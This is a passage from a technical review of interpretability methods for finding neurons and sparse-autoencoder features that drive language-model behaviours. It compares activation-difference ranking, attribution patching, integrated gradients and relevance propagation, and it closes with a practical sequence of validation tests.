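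The researchers looked for features that could reverse this loss. The baseline method ranked features by the difference in their average activation between the model trained on known facts and the one trained on unknown facts. Their method, MoRFI, used all seven training sets. It kept a feature only if its activation rose or fell steadily as the share of unknown facts increased, and if the total change was among the 1,000 largest in each of 1,000 random resamplings of the questions. When the two methods produced lists of equal length, the lists shared only 18% to 41% of their features.

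To see which method was right when they disagreed, the researchers tested the features that the baseline ranked highest among those MoRFI had rejected. They ran 480 tests, amplifying and suppressing each feature in the model trained on unknown facts. Accuracy improved in only 11% of the tests in Llama, 24% in Gemma 2 9B and 33% in Mistral 7B. They grouped the tests by model, by whether the feature had risen or fallen, and by whether they amplified or suppressed it. The average effect was negative in 11 of the 12 groups.

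The next table gives the accuracy with the best feature MoRFI found in each group, followed by the feature's number in brackets. "Rising" features became more active as the share of unknown facts increased.

| Model | No steering | Rising, amplified | Rising, suppressed | Falling, amplified | Falling, suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 19.1% (27191) | 21.5% (20649) | 21.7% (10007) | 23.8% (21682) |
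| Gemma 2 9B | 19.1% | 20.8% (18360) | 22.6% (5152) | 22.7% (5105) | 21.3% (8277) |
| Mistral 7B | 15.7% | 19.6% (41844) | 21.8% (61325) | 20.6% (18848) | 21.9% (7859) |

Five of these 12 features, including three of Gemma's four, were missing from the baseline's lists. Some of the successful features are plausibly related to the facts they helped recover. In Llama, feature 10007 responds to geographic regions and feature 20649 to cities and countries, and the questions that benefited most included ones about countries and capitals.

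The sign of the activation difference was also an unreliable guide. In Llama and Mistral, suppressing a feature that had already fallen worked best for undoing the effect of training on unknown facts, although we would expect to suppress the features that rose and amplify those that fell.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the baseline. The 480 tests covered only features that MoRFI had rejected, and so left out the seven successful features that were on both methods' lists. The features in the table were also the best of hundreds that the researchers steered with, while the rejected features were compared in groups of 40. Still, the successful features' results weren't just luck, because the same settings also raised accuracy on new questions. The average relative gain was 22% in Llama, 10% in Gemma and 31% in Mistral.

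Subtracting the full difference in means as a steering vector raised accuracy in all three models, though the best single features mostly raised it more. Similarly, in the five-neuron example, the whole vector pushed the model in the right direction even though some of its large entries did not.

### Rankings by information and by ablation

Kadir and colleagues ranked attention-head output coordinates in five models in two ways, by the effect of ablating each one and by information gain. To calculate information gain, they sorted each coordinate's activations into eight ranges and measured how much knowing the range reduced uncertainty about whether the model was doing the task. The two rankings had the same top coordinate in only one model. In three others, the top coordinates were different but in the same attention head, and in the last model they were in different heads.

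In four of the five models, the coordinate with the largest ablation effect was also an excellent detector, with an AUROC of at least 0.969, so this disagreement is less serious than it sounds. Several coordinates probably carry overlapping versions of the same signal, so small differences can decide which ranks first. Comparing more of each ranking would be a fairer test than comparing only the top coordinates.

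The larger problem was that some single-coordinate detectors failed on records from a different source. In three models, the detector based on the best single coordinate scored between 0.285 and 0.463, which is worse than guessing. Detectors that used whole heads scored at least 0.971 in every model. A coordinate can affect the output even if its activation distinguishes the two sets only in the data used to select it.

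### Neurons that switch an operator or a language

Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, reports some of the strongest effects from neurons found by activation difference. Liu ran a small number of contrasting prompts and ranked MLP neurons by the difference in their activations, much as contrastive neuron attribution does. But Liu then tested neurons individually, by adding a multiple of each one's output weights $v$ to the residual stream:

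$$h' = h + t\,v.$$

The same $t$ can be a weak push for one neuron and an overwhelming one for another. Liu therefore measured the push relative to the length of the stream, $g = t\lVert v\rVert/\lVert h\rVert$. Since $v$ is usually almost at right angles to $h$, Pythagoras gives

$$\cos(h', v) = \frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}.$$

This cosine is 0 with no push and approaches 1 as the push becomes much larger than everything else in the stream. A neuron gives usable control if, as the cosine rises, the behaviour changes before the text breaks down.

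One such neuron is number 13312 in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Liu gave the model sums such as "3 + 4 =". The model added correctly until the cosine reached about 0.3 (a push of about 0.3 times the length of the stream), then switched to multiplying, so it would answer 12 instead of 7. Its output began to break down at a cosine of about 0.75 (a push of about 1.1 times the length of the stream).

Another is neuron 347 in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B, which switches the model's answers from English to Chinese. It did this on all 12 test prompts, and it still worked when the prompt told the model to answer only in English. For each of the two neurons, Liu also tested ten random neurons from the same layer with pushes of comparable relative size. None had the same effect, and the model continued to add correctly or write fluent English.

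At cosines of about 0.3 and above, the language changed with the first word the model wrote, but the switch to multiplication never appeared before the eighth token at any strength Liu tried. A researcher who measured only the next token would have concluded that the operator neuron did nothing.

Liu checked the ranking more systematically on a third behaviour, refusal. Among 301,056 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, all six known to control refusal were in the top 50 by activation difference. But the top-ranked neuron gave no usable control, because no push to its activation changed refusal while the text stayed coherent. The ranking was therefore useful for choosing which neurons to test, but a high rank didn't guarantee that a neuron would work.

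A ranking by gradient did worse. In Qwen2.5-3B, the top 20 neurons by gradient included none of four known controlling neurons, while Liu's own selection of 19, which excluded neurons likely to break the text, included all four. According to Liu, the gradient missed them because it measures the effect of a very small push, and these neurons change the behaviour only when the push is large. In a group of 61 neurons, the operator neuron ranked last by gradient but first by a second-order measure, which captures how the gradient changes as the push grows. But the second-order measure did not work as a general way to find controlling neurons. When Liu used it to rank 200 neurons, the top candidates had no effect.

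These results don't conflict with the success of integrated gradients in the study by Eswar and colleagues. Liu used a simple gradient for the next token, and did not extend the conclusion to integrated gradients or to methods that follow the output over many tokens. Liu was also looking for neurons that could switch the model's behaviour, whereas Eswar and colleagues were looking for rows it could do without.

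The six-out-of-six result is also partly circular. Liu had used the same kind of activation-difference screen to find five of the six neurons, so their high rankings aren't surprising. Other researchers found the sixth. We can't use the result to estimate how many controlling neurons have small activation differences, because this screen would probably have missed them.

A strong push also differs greatly from a neuron's ordinary activity. The operator neuron normally contributes only a small part of the residual stream, so switching the model to multiplication by pushing this neuron doesn't show that the model relies on it for ordinary multiplication. Liu likewise argues that such neurons select a behaviour that later layers carry out.

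*Atomic Literary Styling* offers only weak evidence against ranking neurons by activation difference. In the study, silencing neurons associated with literary prose often raised GPT-2's score for literary style instead of lowering it. But the study generated text from only three prompts, and it gives its largest effect size as 1.4 in the summary and 3.12 in the tables.

### When single-neuron tests mislead

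Interventions can test a neuron ranking only if their effects are large enough to measure, and for some behaviours the effect of a single neuron is too small. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) examined how consistently ablation identifies neurons that matter for reasoning. It could not distinguish the effects of individual neurons from noise. For groups of neurons, it measured the effects on two halves of the data and calculated the rank correlation between the halves, which was 0.367 for groups of 30, 0.781 for groups of 100, and above 0.8 for larger groups.

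The effects of ablating neurons one at a time also did not add up to the effect of ablating them together. The study compared the sum of the individual effects with the group's effect for 50 groups of 100 neurons. Ablating the whole group had a positive effect in 90% of cases, while the sum was negative in all 50. The group's effect was also typically about a tenth of the sum in magnitude. If we used single-neuron ablation to judge a ranking for this behaviour, we would mostly be comparing the ranking with noise.

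Reasoning is broad and may involve a large part of the model. For narrower behaviours, the effects of an intervention can be easy to measure, but redundancy can still hide them. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* describes six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". The researchers switched off nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers, then removed the six in every possible combination. They measured the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is zero if the predicted probabilities stay the same.

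| Neurons kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only the strongest | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing any one of the six neurons made almost no difference, so testing them one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered. This was true even of the strongest neuron, which could restore most of the behaviour by itself. Removing it together with one particular other neuron raised the divergence to 0.65, and also removing a third raised it to 2.20.

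Other groups in the same model lack this backup. In a group that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Researchers should therefore ablate neurons in groups as well as one at a time before concluding that a ranking picked the wrong ones.

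## Ways to select neurons by their effect, and their own errors

Ranking neurons by activation difference doesn't account for how strongly each neuron affects the behaviour. Other selection methods measure or estimate that effect. They tend to find more influential neurons, but they need more computation and have their own errors.

### Patching neurons one at a time

Activation patching and ablation measure a neuron's effect $e_j$ on the behaviour score $M$ without approximation, but they require a separate run for each neuron on each prompt. With 100 prompts, testing the 352,000 neurons of Llama 2 7B would take 35 million runs. Testing neurons one at a time also misses redundant ones, such as the six "an" neurons.

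### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. We run the model on a positive prompt $x^+$ and a matching negative prompt, and record each neuron's two activations, $a_j^+$ and $a_j^-$. We then make one backward pass, which computes the gradient of $M$ with respect to every activation on the positive prompt. The estimate is

$$\hat e_j = (a_j^+ - a_j^-)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_j}\bigg|_{x^+},$$

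averaged over the pairs. This is the product of difference and sensitivity from the five-neuron example, and it takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair, however many neurons the model has.

The estimate is accurate only if $M$ changes at a constant rate. The earlier saturating neuron raises $M$ by 2 as its activation goes from 0 to 1 and has no further effect. If its activation is 3 on the positive prompt and 0 on the negative one, patching it lowers $M$ by 2. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so attribution patching estimates zero effect. If we start from the negative prompt instead, the gradient is 2 and the estimate is 6, three times the true effect.

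The method can still find neurons that affect a model's accuracy. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used it to rank all the MLP neurons in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, across 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They then took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activations with values from an altered version of the problem, and tested the model on a different task. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5% when they were in different domains.

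In other cases the estimates are nearly useless. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared them with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts for the task about Mary and John, and found a correlation of 0.006 for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large. It summed the scores over each output vector, so this correlation doesn't measure how accurate the estimates are for single neurons. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.946 in one robot-control model, GR00T N1.7, and 0.089 in another, $\pi_{0.5}$. We therefore can't assume that the method will work in one model because it worked in another.

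*AtP* (2024) identifies two causes of false negatives, meaning components that matter but get scores near zero. One is saturated attention. If a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, small changes to its inputs barely shift that attention, though a large change could redirect it. The other is cancellation, in which a component raises $M$ along one path and lowers it along another. If the two estimates nearly cancel, a small error in either can hide a real effect. The paper addresses the first problem by recomputing the attention weights exactly, and the second by dropping random parts of the backward pass so that the two paths don't always cancel.

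Researchers can also correct only the worst estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traced 80% of the error in GPT-2 to four components. Components with large errors on one set of prompts also tended to have them on another, so researchers can use a few exact measurements to find which estimates need correcting. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) flags unreliable scores and recalculates only those, using a second-order term to account for how the gradient changes as the activation changes.

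Taking the gradient halfway between the two states helps too. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that if the data include each swap in both directions, the error of the usual estimate is about twice that of the midpoint estimate and has the opposite sign.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the whole path between the two activations. With $n$ steps, the estimate is

$$\hat e_j = (a_j^+ - a_j^-)\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_j}\bigg|_{a^- + \frac{i}{n}(a^+ - a^-)}.$$

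For the saturating neuron, ten steps put the activation at 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and so on up to 3. The gradient is 2 at the first three points and zero at the rest, so its average is 0.6 and the estimate is 1.8, close to the true effect of 2. More steps would bring the estimate closer.

Each step needs its own backward pass. To score all the neurons in a layer with only ten passes, we have to change their activations together, so each neuron's score is a share of their joint effect. This helps when neurons are redundant. For the earlier redundant pair, with $M = a_1 + a_2 - a_1a_2$, both gradients are zero on a positive example. But if both activations rise from 0 to 1 together, each gradient falls steadily from 1 to 0, so each neuron gets a score of 0.5.

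The main drawbacks are the computation required and the numerical error from using few steps. Activations partway along the path may also never occur on real text, so gradients measured there may be misleading.

### Relevance propagation

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues keep the formula for attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient $\rho_j$ from layer-wise relevance propagation:

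$$\hat e_j = (a_j^+ - a_j^-)\,\rho_j.$$

They calculate $\rho_j$ with a single backward pass that treats certain parts of the model as constants, so it takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching.

Normalisation is one such part. Multiplying the whole residual stream by 1.01 leaves the normalised stream unchanged, so the gradient along the stream's own direction is zero. Multiplying each coordinate by its gradient and adding the results therefore gives zero, even though the stream determines the output. RelP avoids this by treating the divisor as a constant.

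RelP treats Swish similarly. Swish multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1, and RelP holds that number constant. At an input of about −1.28, Swish reaches its minimum of −0.28, so the gradient is zero and attribution patching estimates no effect for anything that acts through this input. RelP instead uses the multiplier at that point, 0.22, as the slope. If the input then rises to 0, the output rises by 0.28, and RelP predicts this exactly. If the input rises to 1, the output rises by 1.01 and RelP predicts only 0.50, which is still closer than attribution patching's prediction of zero.

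A gated neuron multiplies two factors, and gradient-based attribution assigns the whole product to each. If the factors are 2 and 3, each is assigned 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves both values so that they add up to 6.

These changes raised the correlation with exact patching in GPT-2 Large from 0.006 to 0.956. But RelP also holds attention weights constant, so it misses any effect a neuron has by changing where a later head attends. This may often matter little, because Tanyel and Ayvaz found in their tests that freezing the attention weights preserved 90% of the effect of swapping a whole state. However, integrated gradients did better than relevance propagation in the pruning tests by Eswar and colleagues.

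### Small circuits of neurons

In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* applied RelP to individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are". The researchers (Arora, Wu and colleagues) scored neurons on 300 pairs of prompts that differed in whether a noun was singular or plural. They kept the top neurons, set the rest to their average activations, and measured the result on 40 new pairs with

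$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{M(\text{top neurons kept}) - M(\text{none kept})}{M(\text{full model}) - M(\text{none kept})}.$$

If $M$ is 4 in the full model, 0 with every neuron set to its average, and 3.6 with only the top neurons kept, faithfulness is 0.9. They also ablated the top neurons and kept the rest, which should bring faithfulness close to 0.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, counting a neuron separately at each token position. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to do as well, even though it used ten backward passes and RelP used one. The choice of coordinates mattered even more than the choice of method. With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates, which don't form a privileged basis.

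The researchers then studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question they found 257 neurons with high scores, picked 23 with especially clear descriptions, and sorted those 23 into six groups. Rescaling the neurons in one group at a time changed the model's top answer for five of the groups. It did not change the top answer for the group representing the general concept of a state, so even neurons with high scores need to be checked by intervention.

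One neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, had a large effect by itself. It fires on "is" in statements about state capitals. The researchers multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 on 50 questions about state capitals, and in most cases they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

### Selecting without gradients

In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) calculate each neuron's direct effect on the logits of the correct answer from its activation and output weights. They then disable the attention heads that matter most for the task, one at a time, and rank neurons by how much this direct effect falls. The number of forward passes doesn't depend on the number of neurons. Across two vision-language models and four tasks, silencing the selected neurons hurt performance more than silencing those chosen by other rankings.

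The researchers argue that selecting highly active neurons produces many false positives, because some of these neurons suppress the right answer and others write information that later attention heads filter out. But their own score measures only what a neuron writes directly towards the answer, so it can miss an early neuron that affects the answer through later ones.

### Behaviours spread over a long answer

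For a behaviour such as writing in verse, no single token provides a natural $M$. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability of whole answers instead. The paper applies this method to attention heads, but the method could in principle score neurons too.

They first give the model two prompts, such as "Talk in prose. What is time?" and "Talk in verse. What is time?", and save its answers, $r^-$ and $r^+$. They then run the prose prompt $p^-$ again with one head's activation $z$ replaced by its value $z^+$ from the verse prompt, and calculate how much more probable the poem is than the prose answer:

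$$\text{score} = \log P(r^+ \mid p^-,\, z = z^+) - \log P(r^- \mid p^-,\, z = z^+).$$

The log probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so the score includes effects at every token. The researchers average the score over 50 pairs, rank the heads, and steer the top ones. They also test one version that estimates the scores by attribution patching and another that sets each head to zero.

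The table shows how often steering succeeded in three models with 10.7 to 14 billion parameters on three tasks (refusing requests, giving less sycophantic feedback and writing verse). A response counted as a success only if a judging model gave it top marks for the behaviour, relevance and fluency. The figures are averages over many steering strengths and numbers of steered heads. The last column also includes two other ways of steering the selected heads.

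| How heads were selected | Steering with a difference in means | All three ways of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Attribution patching | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Setting heads to zero | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy of linear probes | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.32 | 0.27 |

Attribution patching did as well as exact patching with a small fraction of the compute. Selecting heads by their effect beat selecting them by how well a probe could read the behaviour from them, but not always. For example, probes did much better when the researchers made Qwen write verse by replacing the heads' activations with their averages on verse prompts.

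These averages come from the same prompts that the researchers used to select the heads. On new prompts from other datasets, the success rate was 10% to 30% for sycophancy, 40% to 80% for refusal and 20% to 80% for verse. For some models and tasks, steering every head worked as well as steering a selected few. The score measures how likely the model is to write one particular poem, which is only a proxy for writing verse.

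### Features that detect and features that produce

Researchers who steer with sparse-autoencoder features face the same choice between activity and effect. As described earlier, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* found that few features both fire on the words they represent and make the model write them. To measure this, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov multiply a feature's output vector by the unembedding matrix and take the 20 tokens with the highest logits as the feature's words. The input score is the share of those words among the tokens that activate the feature most strongly:

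$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{\text{strongly activating tokens that are among the 20}}{\text{all strongly activating tokens}}.$$

For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". They take whichever of the 20 words the model then ranks highest, with rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, and calculate

$$S_{\text{out}} = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p \;\;\text{with the feature amplified, minus the same quantity without it.}$$

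This takes only one forward pass per feature. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average number of the feature's words in each steered text from about 0.5 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Discarding features at random gave no significant improvement.

At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, filtering raised the researchers' score on the AxBench benchmark from 0.293 to 0.546. Comparing 0.546 with the 0.191 that AxBench had reported overstates the filter's effect, because the researchers' own run scored higher than that even without it. At layer 31, filtering raised the score from 0.387 to 0.470. The benchmark has one feature for each concept at each layer, so the filter also seems to remove concepts whose features are hard to steer with, which makes the average look better. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) obtained higher steering scores in three models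 with another effect-based selector, which ranks features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared selecting features by correlation and by gradient. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. For each concept they steered with a single feature, either the one whose activation correlated best with the label or the one with the largest product of activation and gradient. For a yes-or-no label, the correlation is proportional to the difference in mean activation between the two classes divided by the feature's overall standard deviation, so it resembles Cohen's $d$.

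The features selected by gradient generally had much larger effects but were slightly less selective. The researchers suggest that this is because the gradient rewards a large effect on the target concept and doesn't penalise effects on other concepts. The test also favours the gradient, because the researchers selected features by their effect on a probe at the model's last layer and then measured success with a probe at the same layer.

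Selecting features by correlation didn't isolate single concepts either. Most features carried information about only one concept, but steering with the best-correlated feature usually changed several concepts. On average, its combined effect on the other concepts was larger than its effect on the intended one.

In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) describe another way good features get low ranks. A sparse autoencoder may split one concept into several similar features, only some of which have large activation differences. In one test, they kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from ranks 51 to 150. Over 32 draws, some of these sets steered better than the top 100. This result alone is weak evidence, since a few of 32 sets could do better by luck.

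They also tried adding features whose output vectors resembled those of the top-ranked ones. When they ranked features by difference in means, the additions raised the success rate at making Llama 2 7B less toxic from 80.8% to 85.3%, but made no difference in Gemma 2 2B.

### What effect-based selectors miss

A gradient describes small changes, but some effects appear only after large ones. This is why the operator neuron in *Leverage Is Not Reach* ranked last in its group by gradient. Attention can behave the same way. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that a small attention weight $w$ becomes large only after its score rises by about $\log(1/w)$, which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. Integrated gradients doesn't fully solve this, because its path ends at the activations from the other prompt, and the effect may appear only beyond them.

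All these methods also depend on the choice of $M$. Suppose we study refusal and define $M$ as the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure". A neuron that promotes the word "Sorry" in any context will get a high score, even if silencing it makes the model refuse with different wording. Measuring the probability of whole answers reduces this problem, and so does checking the selected neurons against a different measure of the behaviour.

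Setting a component's activation to zero can give a misleading score because the model may never produce a zero there on its own. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that selecting heads this way did slightly worse than choosing them at random, averaged over all three ways of steering. Replacing an activation with its average, or with its value on a matched prompt, is usually safer.

We can check for missed neurons without testing each one separately. *AtP* recommends patching random subsets of the components that scored low. If one of these is a neuron with a large effect, a random half will include it about half the time. The chance that 20 random halves all miss it is about one in a million. If all 20 have small effects, there is probably no such neuron, although opposing effects within a subset could cancel its effect.

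### Successful edits at random locations

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that editing selected components can change a model's behaviour as intended even when the model doesn't store or control that behaviour in those components.

They repeated the inference-time intervention of Li and colleagues on Alpaca-7B, using the 16 attention heads from which a probe could best distinguish true answers from false ones. Steering these heads along their differences in means made answers more truthful, and worked much better than steering 16 random heads the same way. This seems like strong evidence that the selected heads are special.

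A difference in means may be a poor edit for a randomly chosen head, so Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers to the same question. With trained edits, random sets of 16 heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both did nearly as well as an edit trained across all the heads. They then trained a separate edit for each of 24 random heads. Five of these matched the edit across all the heads, and none of those five heads had high probe accuracy.

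So an edit at one location can succeed even when edits at many unrelated locations would too. Wang and Veitch conclude that such edits give little or no evidence of where a behaviour is located. Their argument is convincing for trained edits, which can add a behaviour at a place the model doesn't normally use for it. It applies less clearly to patching in activations the model produced on a matched prompt, because nobody optimised those values to change the output. The study also covers only truthfulness in one model, and the selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions.

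### A practical sequence of tests

No single method is reliable enough alone, but several of them together can rule out most of the errors described so far.

1. Screen by activation difference. Compute $\delta_j$ for every neuron at the position where the model is about to produce the behaviour, from at least 100 prompts a side, and keep a generous list of several thousand neurons. This rules out neurons whose average activation barely differs between the sets, which usually can't explain why the behaviour does. It can also discard neurons that the behaviour needs in both sets, so anyone looking for those should skip this step and score every neuron.

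2. Score the remaining neurons by estimated effect. Relevance propagation or integrated gradients is usually a better choice than plain attribution patching, and exact patching on a small sample will show whether the estimates are accurate in this model. This step rules out neurons that detect the property but have little influence on $M$. It's worth also keeping a few neurons with very large activation differences and low scores, in case they matter only when pushed hard.

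3. Intervene at several strengths. Patch the selected neurons with their values from matched prompts, singly and in groups, then try weaker and stronger changes and read the full responses. This rules out errors in the estimates, and it shows whether the behaviour changes before the text breaks down. Testing 50 neurons on 100 prompts at five strengths takes 25,000 runs, compared with 35 million for patching every neuron in Llama 2 7B once.

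4. Compare with random neurons from the same layers. Use several random sets of the same size and change them by comparable amounts. This rules out the possibility that any disturbance of that size in those layers would have had the same effect. If the intervention involves training, train it separately for each random set too, as Wang and Veitch did.

5. Repeat the test on held-out contrasts. These should include new prompts from a different source, with different topics and wording, and ideally a second measure of the behaviour. This rules out neurons that were selected by luck, that respond to an unwanted difference between the original sets, or that affect only the particular words in $M$.
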